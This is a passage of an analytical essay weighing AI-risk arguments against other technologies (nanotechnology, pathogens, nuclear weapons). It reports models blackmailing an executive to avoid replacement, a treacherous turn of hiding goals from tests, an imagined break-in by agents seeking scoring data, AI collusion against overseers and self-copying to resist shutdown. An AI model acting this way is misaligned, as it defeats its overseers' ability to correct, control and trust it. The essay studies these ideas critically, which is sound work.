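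### Two experiments on motivation

Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, tested sixteen models from several companies. In their main scenario, each model managed email at a fictional firm and had instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the messages that the firm was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model at 5 p.m. that day, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, only Gemini 2.5 Flash, of the models they tested this way, blackmailed him, in 3% of runs. The fictional death in the appendix comes from a more extreme scenario in the same work.

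Several models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. This clearly illustrates the claim that knowing what is right doesn't guarantee doing it. It doesn't show how often models would do this in real work, because the researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail was nearly the only way out. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was a test.

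Bostrom's 2012 thesis gave a reason to expect resistance to replacement thirteen years before the results, though he gave no rate and was writing about much more capable agents. I know of no published prediction about the scenario by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, but their theory of human drives, published five months after the results, explains them just as well. Employees facing dismissal sometimes resort to blackmail, and more often in fiction, which is part of the models' training data.

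In *Emergent Misalignment*, a study with a narrower aim, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, such as praising Nazis or proposing that AI should enslave humanity, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect depended mainly on the code's apparent purpose. A comparison model trained on the same flawed programs, but with users who had asked for them for a computer security class, stayed almost entirely normal.

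Yudkowsky and Soares could take the model's admiration for Hitler as proof that people don't get what they train for, since nobody had trained it to admire him. But Barnett and colleagues could use the same result as proof that models organise good and bad behaviour much as people do, so that a model which learns one kind of malice picks up the rest. Neither side had committed to predicting this result in advance. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible outcomes would be, and the researchers rated the actual ones as very surprising.

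Yudkowsky wrote at the time that he wouldn't have predicted the outcome, and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He reasoned that if a model ties all good things together, training it to be good in some ways may make it good in others. This is a counterexample to the complaint that he always finds new evidence compatible with his theory, because he admitted surprise and counted the result against his pessimism. However, the book he published seven months later was as pessimistic as ever.

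### How the criterion has held up

This criterion appeared early. Good stated it in the same 1959 lecture in which he first mentioned extermination, nearly forty years before he suspected that extinction was likely. Bostrom was arguing for it to Yudkowsky in 1998, when Yudkowsky still expected a superintelligence to be moral. Yudkowsky came up with his example of the smiling faces after he had decided that AI was dangerous, so he may have found it while looking for support, but the general criterion didn't come from that search.

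The criterion of differing goals also applies easily outside AI, at least to anything that makes choices. Employers worry about differing goals when they pay salespeople by commission, and voters worry about them when they elect politicians, as Good noticed. A reactor has no goals, so the criterion can't be used to judge whether it is dangerous. Reactors can still be dangerous, and it remains an open question whether having goals is a good enough reason to treat AI more strictly than other dangerous things.

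The weakness of this criterion is that it is hard to test. People can observe what a model does, but several goals can produce the same behaviour, and a model that behaves well may only be doing what its training rewarded. One participant in the 2023 discussion asked how those who say that models don't really care about people could possibly know. Those who say that models do care face the same question. When Barnett asked for a prediction about what models would still be unable to do by 2028, Soares predicted that a model trained only on data up through 1990, if asked what superintelligent machines should do, would not come up with the idea of having them work out what people would want on reflection. He said this was only tangentially a test of the ability in question. He also told Bensinger that he would be fairly impressed if researchers understood models well enough to predict the next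 generation's abilities and quirks before running it. Such predictions would clearly test how well people understand AI, but a model could match all of them and still have bad goals.

The criterion has stayed the same, but the arguments for it have shifted. Yudkowsky and Soares now put much less weight on the difficulty of writing values down and more on the difficulty of making a machine care about them. Soares had published the second argument by 2016, so he didn't invent it to explain away GPT-4. But the first argument has lost much of its force, and the people it helped persuade should now be somewhat less worried, unless they have since found a better reason.

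## Having only one chance to get it right

A machine with the wrong goals would be much less worrying if people could notice the mistake and fix it. Cars and aircraft became safer that way. People who warn about AI think this won't work for a superintelligence, because after its first serious failure nobody would be able to change anything. By this criterion, a technology is dangerous if its makers can't recover from their first big mistake.

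This criterion depends on the previous two. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the usual reasoning in steps. An AI ends up with a goal its makers didn't intend, and almost any goal gives it a reason to resist being switched off or altered. If it has also improved itself into a superintelligence, its resistance succeeds. The claim that there is only one chance is the conclusion of this reasoning, so anyone who doubts an earlier step should doubt the conclusion too, and an author who lists all three criteria hasn't given three separate reasons for alarm. Swoboda and colleagues count the opposite view, that there will be checkpoints where people can intervene, among the three most popular arguments against taking the risk seriously.

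### From the off switch to the first mover

Good came close to the criterion in 1970, in the passage on switching off a machine's power that lukeprog quotes. In it, the machine recommends its operators before it replaces them with robots, and has its opponents ridiculed before it has them imprisoned. People could refuse at several of these points, but they let the chances pass. Good therefore explains how people might gradually lose the power to correct a machine, but not why they would have only one attempt.

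In Thomas J. Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1*, which lukeprog includes in the timeline, a program fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret before turning on people. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge argued that locking up a superintelligence was impractical, because one that thought a million times faster than the people confining it could, over the years, offer them "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

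Yudkowsky put forward a more definite version in his 2006 draft on AI and global risk. He sorted plans for dealing with AI by how many people had to cooperate: everyone, a majority, or one capable group. He dismissed plans that needed everyone. A majority would be enough if most AIs were friendly and could protect people from the few that weren't, but only if the first powerful AI couldn't cause a catastrophe by itself. He thought it probably could. He called this the first-mover effect, meaning that the future depends mainly on whichever mind first passes some key threshold. In the 2006 draft it rests on two assumptions:

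1. The first AI past the threshold could wipe out humanity if it were unfriendly.
2. The same AI, if it were friendly, could stop hostile AIs from arising or doing harm, or could find some other way to keep humanity safe.

He offered three candidates for the threshold. An AI's self-improvement might become self-sustaining and produce a superintelligence within weeks. One AI might solve protein folding three days before a rival and invent nanotechnology six hours before the rival did, then use its lead to shut the rival down. Or one AI might take over the internet's computers first and keep everybody else out. He cited our own species as a precedent, since we were barely ahead of the chimpanzees by evolutionary standards and ended up with all the technology.

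One milestone in the second example has since been reached. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting how a protein folds, and no takeover followed. This is little evidence about the first-mover effect, since AlphaFold can't do much else and Yudkowsky was imagining a general mind. But it does show that an ability can look like part of a threshold in advance and turn out to be a useful tool.

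Only the first assumption implies that a failure would be final. The second is hopeful, because it means a single success would be enough. Yudkowsky thought humanity was doomed if the first held without the second, and compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. If each powerful AI had a 1% chance of causing extinction and none could restrain the others, the chance that at least one of a hundred would cause extinction is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

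Yudkowsky admitted that he had no precise theory behind any of this. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most likely course, but argued that people should plan for them even if they weren't sure. Similarly, a bridge that trucks might cross should be built to hold them, and cars can still use it. If no jump came, he wrote, it should be possible to switch to making a majority of AIs friendly.

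Some preparations for a sudden jump could make a gradual transition more dangerous, but the bridge comparison assumes that preparing for the worst case does no harm in the milder one. A small group trying to build the one AI that will restrain all others may well choose secrecy and speed, while people who expect many gradual steps would want shared testing and patience.

### The treacherous turn

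Bostrom wrote in the preface to *Superintelligence* that it "looks like we will only get one chance", because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. Two ideas in the book support this. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to take control of the world. In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get away with it.

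The excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* tells a story in which driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians. Engineers make the systems smarter, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a more general AI in a closed environment. It behaves better as they increase its intelligence, so they let it out. By then, anyone still warning of danger has a long record of false alarms to overcome.

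A critic could fairly complain that Bostrom built an excuse for failed warnings into his theory. But he did so in 2014, so he can't have been trying to explain away the friendly behavior of later chatbots.

The turn could come about in two main ways. In the first, the AI works out that its makers will alter it if it shows its real goals, so it hides them. The second doesn't need any deception at the start. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, the best way to do this is to be useful and charming. Later it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do this more reliably. Its goal was the same all along, and its early good behaviour was a sincere pursuit of it.

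*Treacherous Turn*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, distinguishes two levels of ability. An agent past the first can take what it wants by force, so it no longer gains from cooperation. An agent past the second can resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals. An AI might reach either level without the other. For example, an AI that hides copies of itself on other people's computers might be very hard to shut down but still unable to take what it wants by force.

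Bostrom added that an AI might not mind being switched off if it expects its makers to replace it with a system that has similar goals. It might even malfunction deliberately, in a way that makes engineers think they have learned something from the failure and trust the next model more. On this view, a test could mislead whether the AI passes or fails. But an AI would have to understand engineers very well to plan such a failure, so this is a reason to distrust only tests of extremely capable systems.

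### What a clean record is worth

Take an AI that, before any testing, has a 10% chance of having bad goals. Let *c* be the share of badly motivated systems that would pass every test anyway, whether by concealment or because good behaviour happens to serve their goals for now. If well-motivated systems always pass, then after a clean record

chance of bad goals = 0.1*c* ÷ (0.1*c* + 0.9)

If all badly motivated systems would pass the tests, *c* is 1 and the chance stays at 10%. If half would pass, the chance falls to about 5%, and if one in ten would, it falls to about 1%.

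How much more testing helps depends on how likely badly motivated systems are to give themselves away. If half of them never do, ten thousand clean tests still leave about a 5% chance of bad goals. But if each has a 1% chance of giving itself away on any given test, independently of the others, fewer than one in a hundred would get through 500 tests, and the chance of bad goals falls below 0.1%. So if concealment is a skill that sometimes fails, Barnett and colleagues are right to give weight to millions of harmless conversations. Those conversations give them much less support against Bostrom's second route, where the AI has nothing to hide yet.

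Good behaviour could even count slightly against a system. If well-motivated systems fail one time in five through honest mistakes and badly motivated ones never fail, a perfect record raises the chance that a system is badly motivated from 10% to about 12%. I don't think anyone should treat today's well-behaved models with suspicion for this reason, but the example shows how much a test's value depends on what we assume about concealment.

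To hide a bad goal, a system has to recognise when people are training or testing it, work out how they want it to behave, and behave that way consistently. Good behaviour by systems too weak to do this is evidence about their goals, so people who warn of a treacherous turn need to say which systems are too weak. Early language models that lost coherence within a page could not have done it. By 2025 some models could do at least part of it. In the blackmail experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often in the runs where it wrote that it was probably in a test. But it wrote this where the researchers could read it, which a competent schemer would not have done.

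Neither Bostrom's story nor the best-known passage on this subject in the 2025 book names a system that was too weak to conceal. Someone who said, for example, that every model released before 2024 was too weak would have to accept those models' good behaviour as some evidence against the fear, though weaker evidence about later models, which engineers train differently. Anyone who refuses to name such a system has set *c* to 1 for all systems, past and future, and can't fairly object when others call the theory untestable.

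### Before, after and in between

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the central difficulty as "navigating the gap between before and after". Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist when people change its goals. After it, the AI would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work on the first try after it.

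Barnett and colleagues reply that power comes in degrees. Microsoft can't be shut down as easily as a tool, but it can't take over the world either. If people genetically engineered their children to be more intelligent, generation after generation, their descendants might eventually be able to defeat everybody else, but others could notice problems and adjust at many stages along the way. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through such stages too, and they think it already has, since language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. During that time, OpenAI released models, saw what went wrong and patched it, without finding a grand solution.

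The definition of "before" is open to this objection because it combines the two levels of ability that the encyclopedia entry separates. An AI that could resist correction but couldn't kill everyone fits neither "before" nor "after". Microsoft is a reasonable illustration of this, although its power depends on employees who can leak, resign or testify in court, and an AI's power might not. The genetic example helps less, because human generations are slow enough to leave ample time to adjust, and the children would start out with ordinary human motives. Yudkowsky applied his argument to such people too, writing in the 2006 draft that a human enhanced far beyond the rest of us would also be a global catastrophic risk.

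Yudkowsky and Soares answer a version of this objection with an analogy to dragons. If people tried to enslave young dragons, it would hardly matter how slowly they grew, because once mature they would "all look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. That's true, but the superhuman descendants in their own example don't exist either, and the dragons illustrate a logical point. An unfriendly young dragon behaves because it would lose a fight, and no test of a small dragon removes that reason for behaving. Many small corrections can therefore each succeed without anyone having tested the last step, where that reason disappears.

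This reply seems right, but it doesn't show that the intermediate stages teach us nothing. Fermi's team learned a great deal from the smaller stages of their pile because they had a theory that connected these to the last one. Without such a theory for AI motives, engineers have to hope that the last step resembles the others. Unfriendly AI systems with patchy judgement should also sometimes overestimate their strength at these stages and strike too early. If many models of increasing ability had real opportunities to do this and none ever did, that would count against the theory, unless its supporters could explain why every one of them waited.

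The patches are harder to interpret than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Suppose ten of a hundred models have bad goals, and tests catch five of the ten. If the company discards those five, five of the remaining 95 are bad, or about 5%. If it retrains them instead, perhaps three acquire good goals and two merely learn what not to do in front of testers. All hundred models now pass, but seven are still bad. Retraining has reduced the number of bad models from ten to seven, but the perfect test results make the improvement look much larger.

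### An imagined break-in

A failure that people catch and correct would be awkward for both sides. Suppose a company is testing the hacking ability of several hundred AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks by themselves with software tools). The company believes it has isolated them, but they work together to break into another firm's computers to look for information on how the test is scored.

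The victim notices and announces the attack. A week after the attack began, the company traces it to its own agents, stops them, pauses some of its training and adds safeguards. A couple of months later, another of its agents gets past the new safeguards, and the company pauses its training again.

Barnett and colleagues could say that these agents fall in the middle ground they described, strong enough to do real damage but too weak to prevent people from stopping them. Yudkowsky and Soares list escaping onto the internet among the things an AI can't do "before", alongside improving itself and inventing new biotechnology. These agents would have reached computers they weren't supposed to reach, but they wouldn't have done the other things on the list. Breaking into someone else's computers is also much less than permanently escaping their makers' control. The agents also wouldn't fit Bostrom's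 story, in which test results keep improving until the turn, because they misbehave early and visibly.

Yudkowsky and Soares could point out that the company took a week to trace the attack to its own agents, by which time the victim had already made it public. The delay did no lasting harm to humanity only because the agents were after something as petty as a scoring system. Agents with larger aims that were better at covering their tracks could have done much more harm in that week.

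I think a case like this would favour Barnett and colleagues on whether people can correct AI systems of that strength, since the company does correct them. But it should reduce anyone's confidence about the last step. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the final safeguards must work the first time, then how often safeguards have worked the first time matters, rather than how often companies eventually fixed them. The imagined company's agents get past its first precautions and then its improved ones. Someone who doesn't believe in a last step can regard this as ordinary engineering.

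### What happened to the fallback plan

All the main parts of this criterion were in print well before language models, but only some came before their authors' conclusions. Good wrote his passage on the off switch decades before he suspected that extinction was likely. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that Yudkowsky realised in 2001 that a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily be friendly, and in 2003 that making it friendly would be hard, so he named the first-mover effect after reaching his conclusion. But part of that idea dates from before his conclusion. His 1999 plan to get a superintelligence built before nanotechnology made sense only if the first superintelligence could protect everybody from what came later, which is close to his second assumption.

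The criterion is general enough that someone who had never heard of AI could apply it. Voters have long worried about a treacherous turn by a politician who respects the law only until he controls the army. The criterion is harder to test. Nobody can safely check what an AI would do if it were strong enough to win, and an advocate who won't name any system too weak to hide its goals also rules out most indirect evidence. But researchers can check whether a model recognises tests, whether it can hide a goal when told to, and whether models that are almost strong enough to win try to do so too early.

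The clearest change is in what Yudkowsky expects if AI improves gradually. In 2006 he thought that without a sharp jump, people could fall back on making most AIs friendly. The 2025 book's dragon analogy leaves no such fallback, because slow growth doesn't help and the dragons all turn together. By then AI had advanced step by step at several companies, so he appears to have changed the criterion to keep his conclusion. In his defence, he had already argued in *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, some months before ChatGPT, that several superintelligences with different goals would find it easier to make deals with one another than with humans, who couldn't verify what the machines intended.

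Unlike the 2006 version, that reason leads to the expectation that AIs will cooperate with one another against the people in charge of them. Agents that cooperated as in the imagined break-in would be only a weak example, because they come from one company and are working on the same test. A better example would be models from rival companies that were trained separately and given conflicting tasks, but still helped each other get around their makers' limits.

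## Whether the same criteria were applied to other technologies

People who want to stop AI but welcome other technologies are not special pleading if they follow a rule that applies equally to all technologies. Bill Joy published such a rule in 2000, and Nick Bostrom published others in 2002 and 2019. In each of them, AI is one of several dangers.

### Things that copy themselves

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) grouped robots, engineered organisms and nanobots (robots the size of bacteria) together because they could all replicate themselves. Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote that a bomb goes off once but "one bot can become many". If a nanobot took, say, an hour to copy itself, one would become about a million in 20 hours and a trillion in 40, unless it ran out of material.

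Joy also worried that a small group or one person could use these technologies to cause mass destruction. Building nuclear weapons required rare materials and secret information, but he thought that knowledge alone would be enough to use the new technologies.

Joy became alarmed before he published his criterion. He traces his unease to a conversation in the autumn of 1998 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots. But he can't have invented the criterion to condemn robots, because Eric Drexler had already applied it to nanotechnology in his 1980s book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler looked forward to nanotechnology, which he imagined as machines building things atom by atom, but he warned that artificial bacteria could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days.

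Joy's criterion excluded ordinary software. He had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that messages could multiply out of control, but he thought the worst they could do was disable a machine or bring down a network. That seems to understate the risk now that so much physical equipment is controlled over networks. Still, a language model is software, so anyone who applied Joy's rule as he wrote it would have worried about a virus before a language model.

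His remedy was as strict as any now proposed for AI. He wanted humanity to give up some lines of research altogether, in genetics and nanotechnology as well as robotics. As a precedent, he cited the United States, which had abandoned biological weapons unilaterally.

### Bostrom's two schemes

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorted dangers by how bad the result would be. Chernobyl, AIDS and both world wars don't count as existential in this scheme, because humanity could recover from them. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan wouldn't count either. Bostrom also thought nuclear reactors had no chance of destroying the planet, though they could lead to weapons that might.

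He then listed eleven ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the shutdown of our computer simulation (if we live in one), a badly programmed superintelligence, and an engineered virus.

Bostrom applied the claim that people get only one chance to all existential risks, writing that "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." This more or less follows from the definition of an existential risk, since nobody learns from their own extinction. But a dangerous technology's first failure need not be the fatal one. People have had decades of accidents and near misses with nuclear weapons to learn from. Anyone who thinks AI will allow no such chance to learn needs a further argument, such as the one about machines that hide their goals.

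Bostrom advised slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. He called this differential technological development. In biology it meant working on vaccines and sensors while delaying weapons. In nanotechnology it meant having defences ready before many groups could build replicators.

Bostrom considered a case in which a laboratory had just developed advanced nanotechnology and dangerous replicators were going to be much easier to build than any defence. He thought countries should agree on temporary limits and close monitoring, put pressure on any country that refused, and as a last resort attack it before it had attacked anyone. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre applied to AI a remedy that Bostrom had published for nanotechnology 21 years earlier.

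Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys, by default, the civilisation that invents it. For most of the paper he set the bar well below extinction, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He described four ways in which a technology could do this:

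- **Type 1:** It makes mass destruction so easy that a few malicious people are enough.
- **Type 2a:** It gives governments or other powerful groups a strong reason to do something devastating, such as striking first in a nuclear war.
- **Type 2b:** It gives a great many people a reason to do slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as with a much worse version of global warming.
- **Type 0:** It carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning people set off the disaster by accident.

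To illustrate Type 1, Bostrom imagined that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thought that more than one person in a million might use such a bomb whatever the punishment. With eight billion people alive, that would be more than 8,000 people, each able to destroy a city.

None of Bostrom's types is specific to AI. In a note, he gives the race to build superintelligence as a possible case of Type 2a, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to somebody more reckless. He thought the builders of the atomic bomb could have faced a similar choice between a risky test and letting Hitler get the bomb first.

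Bostrom's 2019 scheme is poorly suited to singling out AI, although it came five years after *Superintelligence* and he could have designed it for that purpose. The book is mainly about what a machine might want, while three of the scheme's four types depend on what people and governments want. The fourth, Type 0, could include a superintelligence or a particle accelerator that its makers wrongly thought safe.

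He also advised caution about technologies other than AI. He told researchers not to work on bioweapons, or on a laser method of enriching uranium that would make bombs easier to build, and to think twice before speeding up machines that synthesise DNA.

### The nanotechnology alarm

The general rules also have an awkward history, because the most urgent danger that Yudkowsky and Bostrom saw at the time never arrived.

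On 25 March 1999, den Otter (1999) quoted a forecast by Yudkowsky on a mailing list and replied point by point. Yudkowsky had written that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". He expected a nanotechnology war before 2015, possibly as early as 2003. His most realistic date for a self-improving AI that would become superintelligent was 2020, at least five years after the war it might have prevented. His most optimistic date for his own AI project was 2006, and most of his hope lay in the possibility that it would succeed before the war.

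Den Otter thought Yudkowsky was wrong to consider nanotechnology more dangerous than superintelligence. He called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people" and said a superintelligence, which both of them called a Power, would be like a god among monkeys. He planned to escape to Mars and to delay superintelligence until he could become one himself. Yudkowsky (1999) answered the same day that he would rather face a Power than "ravenous goo", because a Power might turn out to be benevolent, while the goo was certain to eat you.

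They were still arguing the following January, when den Otter said that without hard data they should assume a 50% chance that AI would cause human extinction. Yudkowsky (2000) replied, "That's good enough for me!" He wrote that without superintelligence "we're gonna get wiped out by a nanowar".

This isn't as mad as it sounds. Let *a* be the chance that a superintelligence kills everyone, and *n* the chance that nanotechnology does if nobody builds a superintelligence. Suppose also that a benevolent superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology, and that there are no other dangers. Then building one improves humanity's chances whenever

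1 − *a* > 1 − *n*

or, more simply, whenever *a* is smaller than *n*. If *a* is 50% and *n* is 99%, building it raises the chance of survival from 1% to 50%. If *a* is still 50% but *n* is only 5%, building it lowers the chance of survival from 95% to 50%. The advice to hurry therefore depended on the forecast about nanotechnology, and someone whose opinion of AI never changed would have had to reverse it once that forecast failed.

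It did fail. No such war took place before 2015 or has taken place since, and nobody has built Drexler's general-purpose assembler, a machine that could make almost anything atom by atom. Joy was also wrong, or at least early, in thinking that the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was quite likely by 2020. Yudkowsky had changed his advice before the deadline, in the early 2000s, when he stopped expecting a superintelligence to be moral.

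Bostrom made a more careful case for building superintelligence early. In 2002 he argued that a superintelligence would help people develop defences against nanobots sooner, while getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. He also argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later. That reason applied to nanotechnology too, because he thought it was probably impossible to ban any technology with large commercial potential. Nanotechnology also offered some protection against other dangers, since he thought medicine based on it might eventually end the worry about biological weapons. Superintelligence might protect people against more dangers, which is a reason to treat it differently, but the difference is only one of degree.

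At first, Yudkowsky and Bostrom treated AI no more harshly than other technologies, and if anything more favourably. Bostrom ranked a badly programmed superintelligence above an engineered virus as a threat to human survival, yet he put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up.

This evidence also weakens their defenders' case. If today's warnings about AI are right, then the 1999 advice to hurry was terrible, and the person who gave it was also wrong about the danger he feared more. That is another reason to discount his sense of urgency. It does less damage to the general rule, because the mistake was in forecasting that somebody would soon build self-replicating nanobots, which might still be as dangerous as Drexler thought if anyone could build them.

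### The criteria side by side

The table applies Joy's criterion and the three usual criteria for AI to four technologies. The nanotechnology column describes what Joy and Drexler imagined, since nobody has made it.

| | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Self-replicating nanotechnology | Language models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves itself | No | No, though it evolves | No, though it might mutate | Partly |
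| Has goals of its own | No | No | No | Disputed |
| First serious failure is beyond correction | No, but people had to check | Possibly | Yes, if it comes before the defences | Not so far |
| Copies itself | No | Yes | Yes, unless designers prevent it | Partly |

Nuclear weapons came closer to a yes in the third row than the table suggests. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the bomb, realised that a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Nobody could have corrected that failure. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work, ordered calculations. They indicated that the reaction wouldn't happen, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this.

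Calculations of this kind can be wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, and at most 8 million. It released 15 million, because they had assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Bostrom remarks that they were lucky to get this calculation wrong rather than the earlier one. More important for the question of special pleading, physicists asked whether their own technology might allow only one mistake, and they did so 17 years before Good gave his lecture about machines and extermination.

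People could correct the first serious failure of some engineered pathogens, but perhaps not others. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes Australian researchers who wanted to control mice with a contraceptive virus and accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed all of the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. Mousepox doesn't affect people, so the researchers could study what had gone wrong and publish their findings. A human virus that was just as deadly and spread for weeks before anyone fell ill might leave no time to correct the mistake.

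Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and an accident with it only sixth, because a careful engineer could make nanobots that don't replicate or that need some rare chemical to work.

The entries for language models are the most contested. AI does part of the research that goes into its successors, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the process can't yet sustain itself. The blackmail experiments don't settle whether models have goals of their own or only imitate people in stories. Companies have withdrawn or retrained models that misbehaved, but they can't recall a model whose files they have published, so some mistakes are already permanent, though none has been catastrophic. Anyone with the files can copy a language model in minutes, but each copy needs powerful chips, and no model can make its own hardware from dirt, as nanobots supposedly could.

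On this evidence, the four criteria don't single out AI as it exists now. Among existing technologies, only the engineered pathogen gets a plain yes in any row. The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe would get a yes in every row, but a writer can give a hypothetical technology any properties. The yeses for nanotechnology also come from descriptions, by Joy and Drexler, of a technology that has not been built.

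The answers for language models have changed since 2020, while the nanotechnology column has needed no revision since Joy wrote his essay. In 2020 the answer for language models would have been no in almost every row, since that year's models did no useful AI research and nobody had much reason to argue about their goals. This change doesn't prove that language models will eventually get a yes in every row, but it makes the question less hypothetical than it ever was for nanobots.

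Critics can also object that the top two rows are rigged, because no technology except AI could get a yes in either. But AI isn't the only thing that could have goals of its own if people count as well as technologies. When Bostrom looked for civilisations that an invention had destroyed, he found the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, whom Europeans overwhelmed with ships and weapons. He added that better technology probably helped our species to replace the Neanderthals. In those cases the technology belonged to another group with different aims, and the row is about whether a machine could be in that group's position. That's a strange question about a tool, but the reason for asking it comes from these human cases, not from AI.

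### Andreessen's demand for a test

Marc Andreessen, who helped create one of the first popular web browsers and now runs a venture capital firm that invests in AI, rejects the idea that a machine could be in that position. Andreessen (2023) wrote in a June essay that AI is owned and controlled by people, "like any other technology". He asked those who expect it to kill everyone what their testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anybody would know they were getting into a danger zone. He complained that they usually answered only that he couldn't prove it wouldn't happen.

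That answer is as bad as he thinks, because it would condemn every technology. His questions are reasonable, and people who warn about AI can answer some of them better than others. They can say what would show that AI research had become self-sustaining, but have much more trouble saying what would show that a capable model has no hidden goals.

But a claim can be tested without an experiment. Exploding a bomb to test Teller's worry would have been unsafe, so the physicists relied on what they already knew about nuclear reactions. People who work on AI have no comparable theory of how training produces goals. Andreessen's questions therefore remain partly unanswered, but he also has no calculation like Oppenheimer's to show that AI is safe.

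Andreessen's own argument holds up poorly when applied to other technologies. Another investor objected in Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* that Andreessen psychoanalyses his opponents and offers only one sentence about the danger itself. In that sentence, he says that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill you "because it's not alive". A guided missile isn't alive either, but it can kill people. An engineered virus doesn't want anything and may sit in a company-owned freezer, but neither fact would protect anyone once it escaped. Joy chose self-replication as his criterion because the owner of something that copies itself can lose control of it.

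Andreessen widened the accusation in October 2023, when he listed "existential risk" among the names of a six-decade campaign "against technology and against life" (quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023). This is nearly the opposite of accusing people of special pleading, since someone who opposes all technology isn't singling out AI. Neither accusation fits Bostrom well. He wrote in 2002 that permanently failing to develop advanced technology would itself be an existential disaster, and that without technology humanity would have no chance of avoiding one.

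### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more thoroughly for treating AI like other technologies in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI normal because they expect it to change the world only as fast as people and institutions can absorb it, which they think will take decades, and because they think people can stay in control of it throughout. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they consider electricity and the internet normal too.

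Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for AI is electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors at first because they put them where the steam engine had been. The large gains came decades later, after the owners had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially in fields such as medicine where mistakes can cause serious harm. It takes time to turn a better model into a useful product, and more time for that product to change how a hospital works.

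They also deny that intelligence automatically brings power. To do great harm, an AI system would need people to give it authority over something important, and they think it would first have to prove itself on smaller jobs. An AI that took its instructions far too literally would fail at those jobs and never get the bigger ones. For other risks, they rely on ordinary safety engineering, such as monitoring a system, limiting its permissions, and building in ways to stop it.

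The usual reply is that a capable AI with bad goals would do smaller jobs well in order to be given bigger ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as one more engineering problem for developers to work on before and after releasing a system. That seems right for systems that deceive clumsily, but it assumes that engineers will also solve the problem for systems that deceive too well for people to detect.

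Joy's criterion suggests another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The delays they describe are real, but they slow only technologies that depend on customers to adopt them. Electricity spread slowly because every factory owner had to decide to install it, but a virus spreads without anyone deciding to adopt it. AI could also have large effects inside the company that makes it, by speeding up research there, long before hospitals or law firms have worked out what to do with it.

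Narayanan and Kapoor agree with about half of Bostrom's practical advice. They want governments to make society more resilient to attacks and accidents, whatever their cause, and Bostrom wants faster work on disease monitoring, public health and air filters for much the same reason. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with him about slowing anything down, arguing that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power and make society more fragile.

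For now, the comparison with electricity fits language models fairly well, because most of them run where someone has chosen to install them and paid for the computers. It would stop fitting if models could keep themselves running on computers whose owners had never installed them, even after people tried to remove them. By Joy's criterion, AI would then be in the same category as viruses, whatever anyone concluded about its goals.

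## Dated predictions and capability thresholds

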